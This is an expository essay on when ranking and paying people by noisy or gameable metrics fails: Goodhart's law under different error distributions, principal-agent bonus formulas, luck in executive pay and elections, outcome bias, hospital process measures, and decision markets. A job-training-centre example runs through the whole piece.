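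A placement rate can't exceed 100%, so its errors have a limit. But suppose the government ranks centres by their graduates' average earnings. One graduate who sells a company could multiply a centre's average. The course adds 2,000 a year to average earnings in half of the centres and nothing in the rest. Each centre's score is this contribution plus an error. The table shows the share of selected centres whose course works, for three kinds of error.

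| Centres with a score above | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 96% | 88% | 85% |
| 3,000 | 99% | 88% | 94% |
| 4,000 | over 99% | 88% | 85% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 88% | 64% |
| 40,000 | almost 100% | 88% | 53% |

The normal error averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1,000. The exponential error is never negative and averages 1,000. The power-law error is at least 1,000, and its chance of exceeding any larger amount *x* is (1,000/*x*)^2.5.

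To score above 10,000, a centre whose course works needs more than 8,000 from luck, and a centre whose course does nothing needs more than 10,000. With normal errors, luck above 10,000 is far rarer than luck above 8,000. With exponential errors, needing an extra 2,000 always makes the required luck 7.4 times rarer, so a score above 10,000 is no better evidence that the course works than a score above 3,000. With power-law errors, luck above 10,000 is not much rarer than luck above 8,000, so a very high score is only weak evidence that the course works.

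El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a version of each result. When the goal and the error are both normal, the correlation between goal and metric among the selected options falls to zero extremely slowly. When the goal is spread evenly between two limits and the error is exponential, the correlation is exactly zero beyond a certain threshold, and stricter selection neither raises nor lowers the average goal. They call this a weak Goodhart's law.

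The strong version, in which stricter selection does harm, occurs when the goal is spread evenly between two limits and the error follows a power law. The theorem requires the error's probability density to fall in proportion to *x* to the power −*β*, where *β* is greater than 3, so that the variance is finite, and, for technical reasons, not equal to 4. In the earnings example, *β* is 3.5. Among options that pass a high enough threshold, those that score higher on the metric tend to score lower on the goal. This is because options with a lower goal need a larger error in their favor to pass, and under a power law, the larger the error an option needs, the further it tends to overshoot the threshold.

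Even here, the average value of the goal falls only to what a random choice would achieve. In the earnings example, the share of good courses returns towards its starting level of 50%. The decline is also gradual. About one centre in ten scores above 4,000 and only about one in 230 scores above 10,000, so a government with 100 centres would probably never see most of the decline.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit for this kind of error. If the correlation between metric and goal is *ρ*, selecting a share smaller than √(1/*ρ*² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half, and safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits do not apply to metrics in general. With normally distributed errors, the centres in the top 1% were better than those in the top 10%, even though the correlation was 0.45.

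When the goal also follows a power law, the result depends on whether extreme values are more common in the goal or in the error. If a few research projects are worth thousands of times as much as a typical one and luck varies less than that, those projects will get the highest scores, and the correlation between metric and goal approaches 1. If luck varies more, the correlation eventually becomes negative. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, this happened only when they selected about one option in four million.

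Placement rates can mislead in a similar way even without a power law, if some scores are much less reliable than others and nobody knows which. Suppose external factors have a standard deviation of 5 points in half of the towns and 20 in the other half, and contributions have a standard deviation of 5 everywhere. A centre that scores 12 points above average can then be expected to contribute 3.1 points more than average, but one that scores 20 points above average only 1.9 more, because it is very likely in a volatile town. Denrell and Liu (2012) describe the general pattern in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) show in *When More Selection is Worse* that the average skill of those who survive selection can also rise and then fall.

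### When the error depends on the goal

Most of these theorems assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is doubtful for job training. A forklift course contributes more when a warehouse is hiring, so contributions and external factors may rise together. In the American job-training experiment, women on welfare had worse outcomes than other women but appeared to gain more from the programme, so contributions can also be larger when external factors are worse.

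Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. In their first case, the goal and the error are jointly normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c* (a measure of how far they move together). When the metric exceeds a very high threshold *m*, the average goal is approximately

*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

If the goal varies more than the error (*a* > *b*), this average keeps rising with the threshold, even though the correlation between goal and metric among the selected options falls to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this a benign Goodhart's law.

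The training centres don't meet that condition, because *a* is 25 and *b* is 100. If contributions and external factors are unrelated, the fraction is 0.2, the reliability from before, and selection still helps. But if the courses help most where jobs are scarcest, and *c* is −30 (a correlation of −0.6), the fraction becomes −5/65, and a centre that scores 20 points above average contributes about 1.5 points less than the average centre. The government would then do better to choose at random, even though every distribution is normal and nobody has cheated. Such a reversal is impossible when the goal varies more than the error, because *c* can never be negative enough to outweigh *a*.

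Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case combines an exponentially distributed goal with a power-law error that tends to be largest when the goal is smallest. An example would be boom towns where some people make fortunes and a training course adds almost nothing. As the threshold rises, the centres that pass it come increasingly from such towns, and the average goal falls to zero, its lowest possible value. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is thinner. Doubling the threshold divides the average goal by about four if *β* is 3 and by about eight if *β* is 4. This single constructed example shows that such a collapse is possible, but not how often it happens.

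In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but extreme errors are more common when the goal is worse. Selecting for ever higher scores on the metric then makes the average value of the goal fall without limit. A government that checked the error's average and variance at every level of the goal would not detect this problem.

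### When the highest score is still the best choice

One objection to drawing practical conclusions from this is that a government that knows its metric differs from its goal, but not in which direction, should still choose the option with the highest score. Suppose centre A scores 68 and centre B scores 60, and A's score is as likely to be 10 points too low as 10 points too high. The two possible errors cancel out, so A's expected value is still 68 and the government should choose A. In general, if every possible correction to the metric is exactly as likely as its opposite, the option with the highest score also has the highest expected value.

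The argument is valid, but it requires the errors to be symmetric after the government has seen the scores. In the normal example, external factors are as likely to help as to hurt across all the centres, but they add an average of 16 points for a centre that scores 20 points above average. The top centre is still the best choice because every score shrinks by the same proportion. But if one centre scores +20 in a single year and another averages +12 over four years, the centre with the higher score is the wrong choice, even though the errors in both scores are symmetric.

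Choosing the highest score is safe, whatever the distribution of contributions, if three conditions hold. The errors must be independent of the contributions, they must have the same distribution for every centre, and that distribution must be log-concave, meaning that each further point away from the most likely error makes errors rarer by at least as large a factor as the previous point did. Normal and exponential errors meet the last condition, but power-law errors do not, even if they are symmetric. The errors also fail it in the example where half of the towns are volatile and nobody knows which, because they become rarer quickly at first, then more slowly once they are too large to come from the other towns.

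Knowing how the metric fails can also break the symmetry. If the government has seen centres push people into one-week jobs to raise their placement rates, it knows that very high rates are more likely to overstate a centre's value than to understate it. It should then correct the highest scores downwards, which may change which centre ranks first.

The government may be wrong to expand the top centre even when it is the right one to choose. Suppose expansion is worth the money only if the centre contributes at least 5 points more than average. The top centre of ten typically leads by 17 points in placement rate, but after shrinkage its expected lead in contribution is 3.4 points, so the government should not expand it.

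## Paying for results that are only partly controlled

The regional government could also leave all 100 centres open and pay each manager according to how many of her trainees find work. It would then be using the placement rate to influence what managers do rather than to identify the best ones. Even a score that depends mostly on luck can do this, as long as extra work raises it. But luck also makes the managers' pay unpredictable, and most people want to be compensated for that.

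### Effort, luck and risk

Economists analyse such arrangements with a principal-agent model. A principal, such as a council, hires an agent, such as the centre's manager, but cannot see how hard the agent works. It sees only a result that mixes effort with chance. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), the economist Bengt Holmström writes this result as

*x* = *e* + *ε*

where *e* is effort and *ε* stands for external factors and measurement errors. "Effort" covers anything that helps the council and costs the manager something, such as visiting employers who have never hired a trainee.

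A fixed salary would give the manager no financial reason to make those visits, but paying her the full value of every placement would expose her to all the risk of the local economy. Between the warehouse year and the year of the lost shift, the placement rate fell by 16 points, or 32 jobs, although she had worked just as well. The council values a job at 20,000, so her pay would have fallen by 640,000.

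Hidden effort and chance don't always cause a problem. If the manager did not mind risk, the council could charge her a fixed fee for running the centre and let her keep the full value of the results. She would then choose the right amount of effort. Bad luck would also be harmless if its effect had a known limit. Suppose a manager who works properly places at least 90 trainees even in the worst year. The council could pay her a fixed salary and impose a severe penalty for any result below 90, which she would never incur if she worked properly.

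Usually, though, the effect of luck has no known limit and the manager dislikes risk. She will accept a risky contract only if the council raises her average pay enough to make up for the risk.

### The best bonus rate

Suppose the manager gets a fixed salary *a* plus a share *b* of the value of her results. Her effort *e* costs her *ce*²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last, and a larger *c* makes the cost rise faster. The effect of external factors on the value of her results has variance *v*, and *r* measures her dislike of risk. Under the usual assumptions (normally distributed external effects and a particular form of risk aversion), an uncertain income is worth its average minus *r*/2 times its variance to her. Her pay includes a share *b* of the external effects, so its variance is *b*²*v*. The best value of *b* then follows in three steps.

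1. The manager chooses the effort that maximises *be* − *ce*²/2, which is *e* = *b*/*c*.
2. She and the council together gain *e* − *ce*²/2 − *rb*²*v*/2. The salary drops out because it only moves money from one to the other. Substituting *b*/*c* for *e* gives *b*/*c* − *b*²/(2*c*) − *rb*²*v*/2.
3. This is largest when 1/*c* − *b*/*c* − *rbv* = 0, so

*b* = 1 / (1 + *rcv*)

With no external factors, *v* is zero and the manager should get the full value of her results. If *rcv* is 1, the best rate is 0.5, and if *rcv* is 9, it is 0.1. The best rate is lower when results are noisier, or when the manager is more cautious or responds less to money. But it stays above zero while *v* is finite, so noise alone does not make a score unfit for setting pay.

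Noise still causes large losses. In this model, *b* also equals the council and manager's combined gain as a share of what they could achieve if the council saw her effort. When *b* is 0.5, they lose half of that achievable gain, one quarter because she works less hard and another quarter because she bears risk.

The average level of the external factors does not appear in the formula. If 45% of trainees would have found work anyway, the manager has the same incentive to place one more as she would if the figure were 65%. The council can set her salary from the centre's usual placement rate, which is on record. It can therefore give her a sensible bonus without knowing the centre's contribution, provided that her effort raises placements, but it still won't know whether the centre is worth its budget of 400,000.

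The constant bonus rate is an assumption. The economist James Mirrlees showed that when luck follows a normal distribution, an employer could in theory do almost as well as if it saw the worker's effort. It would pay a steady salary and impose an enormous penalty for extremely bad results, which would be overwhelming evidence of idleness. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic and gives a practical reason for preferring a constant rate. A salesperson paid for reaching a monthly target may push sales into the next month if she is far below the target or has already reached it. Under a constant rate, each additional sale always earns her the same amount.

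### Which information belongs in the contract

The council needs more information to reduce *v*, which would raise the best bonus rate. *Moral Hazard and Observability* (Holmström, 1979) shows that an imperfect extra signal improves a contract based on the result alone if and only if it adds information about what the agent did, given the result. Economists call this the informativeness principle. Even a very noisy signal can qualify. It can be evidence of effort, like a log of visits to employers, or evidence of luck, like the number of vacancies in town.

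Suppose good locks affect whether burglars get in but not how much they take. A burglary insurance policy should then make the policyholder pay a fixed amount after each break-in, which gives her a reason to fit locks, and cover the rest of the loss, however large it is. The principle excludes making her pay more after a bigger theft, because that would only add to her risk.

Other centres' results can be informative because they show how hard the year was. Paying people partly by comparison with their peers is called relative performance evaluation, and it uses peers much as a researcher uses a comparison group. Suppose the external factors at a neighbouring centre have the same variance as the town's and a correlation of 0.8 with them. If the neighbour does better than expected, the council subtracts 0.8 of the excess from the manager's result. This leaves a variance of

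*v* × (1 + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.36*v*

If *rcv* starts at 1, the best bonus rate rises from 0.5 to 1/1.36, or about 0.74. The combined gain rises from 50% to 74% of what it would be if the council saw her effort.

Subtracting the neighbour's whole excess would leave 0.4*v*, which is nearly as good. But if the correlation were only 0.3, subtracting the whole excess would leave 1.4*v*, which is more noise than before. Subtracting 0.3 of it would leave 0.91*v*. A council that compares its manager with a poorly chosen peer can therefore add randomness to her pay, unless it gives the comparison the right weight.

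Holmström warns that comparing managers with each other can also discourage cooperation or encourage collusion. Two managers within commuting distance of each other might stop sharing news of vacancies, or agree that neither will work very hard.

Many economists regarded the informativeness principle as one of the few general results about hidden effort. *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2018) re-examined it without the original assumption that the principal only has to stop the agent from gaining by small changes in effort. A manager may be most tempted to neglect the centre completely and take a second job. A signal that reveals slight slacking but not complete neglect would then be informative about effort but useless to the council.

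### When part of the job cannot be measured

According to the formula, the council should pay the manager the full value of anything it can measure perfectly. Yet many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and their workers respond strongly to bonuses. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) argue in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* that this is because most jobs consist of several tasks, and a bonus for one draws effort away from the others.

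Suppose the manager divides her time between placing trainees in jobs, which the council counts exactly, and mentoring them so that they keep those jobs, which nobody measures. Every hour she spends on mentoring is an hour she can't spend on placements. If she is otherwise indifferent between the two, she will stop mentoring when offered even a small bonus for placements. With a fixed salary, she has no reason to neglect either task and can divide her time as the council asks. This works only if she will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, as many people will.

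If the council can measure mentoring only poorly, it should reward both tasks at the same low rate. It can also split the job, so that one employee places trainees for a large bonus and another mentors them for a salary. The economist Derek Neal has proposed something similar for schools, where teachers who specialise in social skills would not be held accountable for narrow test results.

Holmström cites evidence from the American electronics industry that fits this theory. Independent sales agents earned only commission and could sell other manufacturers' products, while employed salespeople earned fixed wages and could sell only their employer's products. Firms were more likely to use employees where individual performance was hard to judge or where tasks other than selling mattered more. But strong incentives can also work inside a firm. Safelite, which replaces car windscreens, successfully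 introduced pay per job, although it had to change other parts of its organisation to do so.

### Noisy metrics and distorted metrics

A metric can also reward the wrong work even when it contains no noise. The economist George Baker studied this problem, and Holmström illustrates it with two activities that raise the metric equally, although the principal values only one.

For the centre, let *e*₁ be work that leads to lasting jobs and *e*₂ be work that leads to one-week jobs timed to coincide with the council's survey. The placement rate is *e*₁ + *e*₂, but the council values only *e*₁. If the two kinds of work cost the manager *e*₁²/2 and *e*₂²/2, she does an amount *b* of each. The combined gain is then *b* − *b*², which is largest when *b* is 0.5. That gain is 0.25, again half of what they could achieve if the council saw what she did.

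So a perfectly precise metric can justify the same weak bonus as a very noisy one, but the remedies differ. Comparing the manager with her peers or averaging over several years reduces noise and justifies a stronger bonus, but it doesn't discourage the one-week jobs. To do that, the council has to change what it counts. It might switch to graduates' earnings over three years, which are noisier but harder to inflate with short jobs. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much noise it adds.

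The American bank Wells Fargo rewarded branch managers for selling more products to existing customers. As the bank raised its sales targets, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. According to Holmström, these accounts earned the bank only about $2.6 million, while the penalties came to $185 million and the damage to its reputation cost far more. The bank could count the accounts exactly, and external factors had little to do with the scandal.

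### Executives who gain from luck

If company boards followed the informativeness principle, they would remove observable luck from chief executives' pay. *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2001) tested whether they do. In this kind of test, researchers first estimate how much of a company's performance came from observable shocks beyond the executive's control. Then they compare how pay responds to that part with how it responds to performance in general. If boards removed all such luck, pay would not respond to the part that came from these shocks.

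Using several measures of luck, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that executives' pay rose as much for a dollar their company gained by luck as for any other dollar. They attribute this to "skimming", in which executives have gained control of how their own pay is set. Their finding that better-governed companies paid less for luck supports this explanation.

Other economists have suggested a more innocent explanation. When a whole industry booms, rival companies will offer more for an experienced executive, so a board may have to raise her pay to keep her, even if she did nothing to cause the boom. The link with governance is harder to explain this way, but that link doesn't show how much of the pay for luck was skimming. Researchers have also disagreed about whether boards reward good luck more readily than they punish bad luck. The answer can depend on the many choices researchers make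 when separating luck from skill.

A board has not necessarily failed if pay depends on luck. Even under the formula, the manager of the training centre bears some luck, because the council cannot reward her effort without exposing her to it. The stronger criticism is that boards could easily have removed much of the luck in pay, since they can look up an oil price or an industry average.

### Riskier work with stronger incentives

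The formula predicts weaker incentives in riskier settings. Prendergast (2002) reviewed the evidence in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* and found little support for this.

| Who bears the risk | Studies that found stronger incentives where risk was higher | Studies that found weaker incentives | Studies that found no clear relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 3 | 3 | 5 |
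| Sharecroppers | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Franchisees | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The studies found that sharecroppers, farmers who give their landlord part of the crop, kept a larger share where returns were more variable. A franchisee's income depends heavily on her shop's results, unlike that of a manager employed by the chain. Three of the five studies found that franchising was more common in riskier businesses.

Prendergast explains the pattern with a construction company that has projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so it makes most of the decisions itself, watches what the local manager does, and pays him a salary with a small bonus. In Armenia it knows much less, so it leaves the decisions to the manager and ties his pay to the project's profit to give him a reason to decide well.

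In the simplest version of the model, the manager can work on either of two tasks. Their returns have the same average and a standard deviation of *σ*, and only the manager can see which task is better this year. If the company chooses for him, it gets the average return. If he chooses the better task, the company gains *σ*/√π (about 0.56*σ*) more on average. But unless his pay depends on the results, he will choose the task he enjoys. The company will pay by results when this gain exceeds the additional cost of measuring output, which is more likely when *σ* is large.

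This result is consistent with the formula because the two models describe different kinds of uncertainty. In the formula, *v* is variation that hides the manager's effort. Prendergast's *σ* is uncertainty about which work is worth doing, and he assumes that the manager doesn't mind risk in order to keep the usual trade-off out of the calculation. He accepts that both effects exist, and that stronger incentives in riskier places make sense only where output is hard to fake. If accounts are easier to falsify in Armenia than in Canada, the company may do better to pay a salary in Armenia.

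Comparisons between occupations may also fail to separate *r* from *v*, since people who mind risk less are more willing to take risky work. A study of sharecropping that accounted for how farmers and landlords choose each other found that wealthier farmers were more likely to rent land outright and so bear the whole risk. The standard theory predicts this if wealthier people can bear risk more easily.

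The formula is therefore more useful for setting one manager's bonus than for predicting which occupations have bonuses. A council in a volatile town might reasonably tie a manager's pay strongly to placements if the manager knows far better than the council which employers to approach.

### Voters and the price of oil

Elections also reward or punish politicians for results they only partly control. In *Are Voters Rational?* (2002), the economist Justin Wolfers examined elections for American state governors and found that voters use a form of relative performance evaluation, judging their state's economy against the national economy.

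But the comparison removes only some of the luck. In oil-producing states, voters tended to re-elect governors when the oil price rose and remove them when it fell. In a newspaper column, *Oil prices may make US voters swing*, Leigh and Wolfers (2002) describe the opposite effect in the industrial rust belt, where higher oil prices hurt incumbents. Governors also benefited from national booms and suffered in national recessions in states whose economies rise and fall more sharply than the nation's. Suppose such a state grows by 3% when the nation grows by 2%, whoever is governor. A voter who subtracts the national figure still credits the governor with the extra percentage point. This is the same mistake as giving a neighbouring centre the wrong weight.

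Voters also judge national governments on results that governments only partly control. *Reversal of Fortune for Political Incumbents* (Arezki, Djankov and colleagues, 2021) covers 198 national elections in 48 democracies. In developed countries that import oil, rises in the oil price lowered incumbents' chances of re-election, apparently by slowing consumption growth.

*Economic Geography and Economic Voting* (Ebeid and Rodden, 2006) presents voters as more discerning. It reports that the link between a state's economy and its governor's share of the vote is weaker in states that rely heavily on farming and natural resources, where weather and commodity prices make growth a poor sign of a governor's competence. Voters there may discount economic news in general and still overlook the particular effect of oil.

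Voters may be rational even if luck clearly affects their votes. *Learning about Voter Rationality* argues that shocks should affect elections even when voters are rational, because they change what voters can learn about the people in office. Suppose voters re-elect any governor they have learned nothing new about, and half of governors have not prepared for a flood. A flood shows voters whether their governor prepared, so governors will lose more often after floods, even though no voter blames them for the rain. The argument could also apply to oil prices if a slump reveals more about a governor than a boom does, but this is less obvious than in the case of floods.

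### Whether people should answer only for what they control

Accountants have a controllability principle, which says that someone's rewards should depend only on factors she controls. It seems unfair to cut the pay of the centre's manager because a large employer dropped a shift. It seems even more unfair in the principal-agent model, where the contract makes hard work worth her while. The council therefore expects her to have worked hard, and a bad result does not change its mind. The council cuts her pay anyway, because she would have had less reason to work hard if she had known that it wouldn't.

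The usual defence of paying people for results they only partly control is that they agreed to the risk and earn more on average for bearing it. This is a good defence for a manager who negotiated her contract and could have refused it, but a much weaker one for a teacher whose state introduces a new rating system halfway through her career, particularly if her salary doesn't rise to compensate.

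Nobody can apply the controllability principle literally to a result such as the placement rate, because external factors affect it. A literal reading would also rule out comparisons with other centres, whose results the manager doesn't control, even though such comparisons make her pay depend less on luck. Holmström therefore reinterprets the principle to mean that pay should depend on the most informative measure available. He also warns that the measures employees control best are often narrow, such as costs. For example, the manager could reliably cut the centre's costs by cancelling courses.

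People can also prepare for shocks they did not cause. An oil executive cannot set the oil price, but she decides how much to drill and how much debt the company should carry, given that the price could fall. Holmström advises against fully removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay because this would distort their investments and other important decisions.

The manager of the training centre has similar choices. She can't stop the large employer from cutting a shift, but she can teach skills that other employers want. Suppose the extra work would cost her the equivalent of 10,000 and would save eight jobs, worth 160,000 in total, if the employer cut the shift. If the chance of a cut is one in four, the expected benefit is 40,000, so she ought to prepare. With a bonus rate of 0.5, her expected gain is 20,000, which gives her a reason to prepare.

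If the council excuses her from every loss that follows from the cut, she gains nothing from the effort of preparing. The council can protect her from much of the bad luck and still give her a reason to prepare by comparing her centre with others that lost a similar employer. If each of those lost 16 placements and hers lost eight, she should get the bonus for the eight it didn't lose. She will still earn nothing for preparing for a cut that never comes, unless the council also rewards the decision to prepare.

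## Judging decisions instead of outcomes

The council could reward the manager's decision to prepare without waiting to see whether the employer cuts a shift. When she decided, the expected benefit was four times the cost of 10,000, and nothing the employer does later changes that. But in three years out of four the employer won't cut a shift. A council that looks only at results will then think she wasted 10,000, and a colleague who ignored the risk will look thriftier.

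Decision analysts therefore propose judging what people did by what they knew at the time. One of them, Ward Edwards, regarded every real decision as a bet and wrote that its evaluation "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome" (quoted in Baron and Hershey, 1988, *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*). Luck after the decision cannot affect such a score. The council also does not have to work out how many trainees would have found work anyway. But it does have to know what options the manager had, what she knew about them and how likely each result was, which can be harder to find out than a placement rate.

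### Outcome bias

People find it hard to ignore results even when they have all this information. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions. In one, a doctor decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, success raised the rating by 0.70.

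The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should have counted. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher. The experiment had only twenty students, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 people online and found the same effect.

The students might have suspected that a doctor knew more than the description said, so Baron and Hershey switched to bets on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could know more than the odds. In one case, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the sure money, they rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, although he received $200 either way.

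Outcome bias also affected whom people trusted. In the last experiment, 111 students imagined that another student was drawing cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 for a red card. The other student could draw from a deck that was half red or from one whose mix nobody knew. In one version, the other student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching was a mistake after a red card, which suggested that the unknown deck was mostly red, but the right choice after a black card. Yet when the other student won both draws, 13 participants became more willing to let that student choose for them and one became less willing. When the other student lost both, three became more willing and 12 less.

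A council with the same bias would tend to replace careful managers after bad years and keep careless ones after good years.

### When a bad result is evidence of a bad decision

Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be fair evidence about a decision when the judge does not know everything the decision-maker knew. A council is usually in that position. Suppose half of all managers prepare properly for shocks. Those who do have a bad year 20% of the time, and those who don't have one 40% of the time. If the council knows nothing else about a manager, a bad year raises the chance that she was unprepared from 50% to

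0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 67%

If an inspector has already read her plans and confirmed that she prepared, the bad year adds no information about her preparation. Holmström's informativeness principle implies that her pay should not depend on the bad year in that case.

Outcomes are also useful when decision-makers have a reason to mislead the people judging them. A manager who failed to prepare for a cut can claim afterwards that she had put its chance at one in a hundred. The council can guard against this by asking for her estimates in advance and checking them against the outcomes of many decisions, rather than judging her on any single outcome. If she gives a 25% chance to each of 20 unrelated risks, about five should happen, give or take two. If ten do, her estimates were poor, and the decisions she based on them may have been poor too.

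### Heart attacks: treatments given and deaths

Hospitals treat the same conditions repeatedly, so researchers can often define good care in advance. A process measure records how often staff provide that care, for example, the share of heart-attack patients who get aspirin. The usual alternative is a risk-adjusted death rate.

In *Detecting differences in quality of care*, Mant and Hicks (1995) calculated how much data is needed to detect a difference between two hospitals by judging decisions and by judging outcomes. They started with four treatments that trials had shown to reduce deaths from heart attacks: aspirin, clot-dissolving drugs, beta blockers and ACE inhibitors. On generous assumptions, using all four whenever appropriate would cut the death rate from 30% to 14%. In a typical district hospital with 450 heart attack patients a year, that would save 74 lives a year.

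They then imagined two hospitals with identical patients. Hospital A uses none of the treatments, and 30% of its patients die. Hospital B uses them for some patients and has fewer deaths. The table shows how much data is needed from each hospital for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Death rate at hospital B | Comparing deaths | Comparing treatments given |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 1 year (450 patients) | Under 2 weeks (12 patients) |
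| 25% | 3 years (1,350 patients) | About 3 weeks (27 patients) |
| 29% | 73 years | 4 months |

A death rate of 25% corresponds to giving the treatments in 31% of the cases where they could be used. The hospitals differ by 31 percentage points in treatment but only five in deaths. The number of patients needed to detect a difference falls with the square of its size, so a difference about six times as large needs roughly a fortieth of the patients. Most patients survive without the drugs and some die despite them, so counting only deaths hides much of the difference in care.

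The comparison favours death rates by assuming perfect adjustment for differences between patients, but it also favours process measures because the hospitals differ only in treatments already known to work. Mant and Hicks acknowledge that the skill of a cardiac arrest team also affects survival, and a count of prescriptions would miss it. If such skills matter a lot, death rates are more useful than they appear in the table.

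With good trials, a process measure can be used to estimate a hospital's contribution. If using the treatments fully lowers the death rate by 16 points, using them 31% as often as possible lowers it by about five points, which saves about 22 lives a year. The counterfactual comes from the trials' control groups, so nobody has to guess how many of the hospital's own patients would have died without the drugs. The estimate depends on the drugs working as well in this hospital as they did in the trials.

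### What a process measure can miss

Evidence about what works can also turn out to be wrong. An earlier pooled analysis of trials suggested that intravenous magnesium might help heart-attack patients, but Mant and Hicks report that large later trials did not support this. A regulator who had added magnesium to the checklist could have scored hospitals precisely while giving them credit for a treatment with no proven benefit.

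Even a sound checklist may cover only a small part of good care. *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001) points out that outcomes can reflect all aspects of care and matter more in themselves. Studies disagree about whether hospitals that follow recommended processes have fewer deaths. According to *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates*, one study that used a checklist to review case notes found that they did and another found that they did not. The checklists' limited coverage may be one reason for the disagreement, and the noise in death rates may be another.

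Process measures have still become a routine way of judging hospitals. *Composite measures of quality of health care*, a 2022 review, notes that they are especially attractive when the outcome takes years to appear, as with cancer recurrence. In the United States, thousands of hospitals have reported how often they give heart-attack patients aspirin and other recommended drugs. Reporting was voluntary, but hospitals had a financial incentive to take part. A process measure needs far fewer patients than a death rate, but many hospitals still have too few. *Are AMI Patients with Comorbid Mental Illness More Likely to be Admitted*, which used the 2008 figures, had to exclude 1,547 of 4,483 hospitals because they didn't have at least 25 eligible patients for any measure.

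Once a hospital's income or reputation depends on the checklist, staff have a reason to satisfy it with as little effort as possible. The American scores count only eligible patients, so a hospital could raise its score by recording more patients as unsuitable for a drug. Similarly, if the council paid the centre's manager for each visit to an employer, she could make her log look good by visiting the same friendly café owner every week.

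Anyone who judges by a checklist also assumes that its author knows better than the person doing the job. That is reasonable for giving aspirin after a heart attack, but much less so for choosing which employers to approach. Requiring the manager to follow a standard procedure would protect her from blame for bad luck, but would also stop her from using what she knows about the town. To judge her decision fairly, the council has to ask whether it was sensible given the information she had, which the council can't fully determine from a list of approved actions.

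### Decision markets

If the council does not know what a policy is likely to achieve, it could ask people to bet on the result. The economist Robin Hanson proposed such decision markets in 1999 and later called a form of government based on them "futarchy". Traders forecast a measure of welfare under each policy, and the government adopts the policy with the better forecast.

Suppose the council is deciding whether to expand the training centre. It opens one market on next year's employment rate if the centre expands and another on the rate if it doesn't. Once the council decides, it refunds all bets in the market for the option it rejected. A year later it settles the other market using the actual employment rate. Traders who know something useful can profit from it, so the prices should reflect what they know.

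These prices are forecasts of what will happen if the council chooses an option, which can differ from the effect of choosing it. Suppose there is an even chance that the large employer will cut a shift. Employment will be 80% with a cut and 90% without one, and expanding the centre adds two points in either case. The council will hear about the employer's plans before it decides, but the traders won't. It will expand the centre 80% of the time if a cut is coming, in order to help, and only 20% of the time otherwise. Well-informed prices would then be

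- if the centre expands: 0.8 × 82 + 0.2 × 92 = 84%
- if it doesn't: 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 90 = 88%

Expansion appears to lower employment by four points when it actually raises it by two. The traders are reasoning correctly, because they know that an expansion would probably indicate bad news from the employer, and they would lose money if they ignored that. This is confounding, the same problem that affects a comparison between keen trainees and other unemployed adults. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, described the problem using the example of a market on whether electing a particular president would lead to a nuclear attack.

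In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the blogger Dynomight argued that the problem remains even if the market makes the decision. In the post's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (a 59% chance) or always lands tails (a 41% chance). Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads, and the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B, because she will get her money back if other traders discover that B always lands tails and its price falls, and she will win if they discover that it always lands heads.

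Dynomight also proved that no system of payouts can fix this if the organiser refunds bets when the price is too low. Two traders might agree about what will happen if the bet goes ahead but disagree about what would have happened if it hadn't. A refund is the same whatever would have happened, so they have the same reason to bid, and the price cannot reflect their disagreement, even though that disagreement affects how good they think the option is overall.

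### Hanson's replies

Hanson had known about this problem for decades and calls it decision selection bias. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, his reply to the coin examples, he agrees that the price of coin B would be far above 59 cents. He attributes this to new information appearing after traders set a price but before someone decides. Bolton Bailey ran the coin bet as a real market in which traders learned the truth about coin B a day before the close. Traders at first priced coin B well above coin A, but the closing prices reflected the true chances, as Dynomight acknowledged.

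Hanson therefore recommends announcing decisions shortly before making them, and letting officials with inside information trade. If the timing is uncertain, he would run a new market before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. These remedies should work if the price already reflects all the information that could affect the decision. That condition is hard for a town council to meet, because if it promises to follow Friday's noon price, it has to ignore whatever the employer tells it on Friday afternoon. Letting officials trade would bring their information into the price, but they could also profit from news the public has a right to hear.

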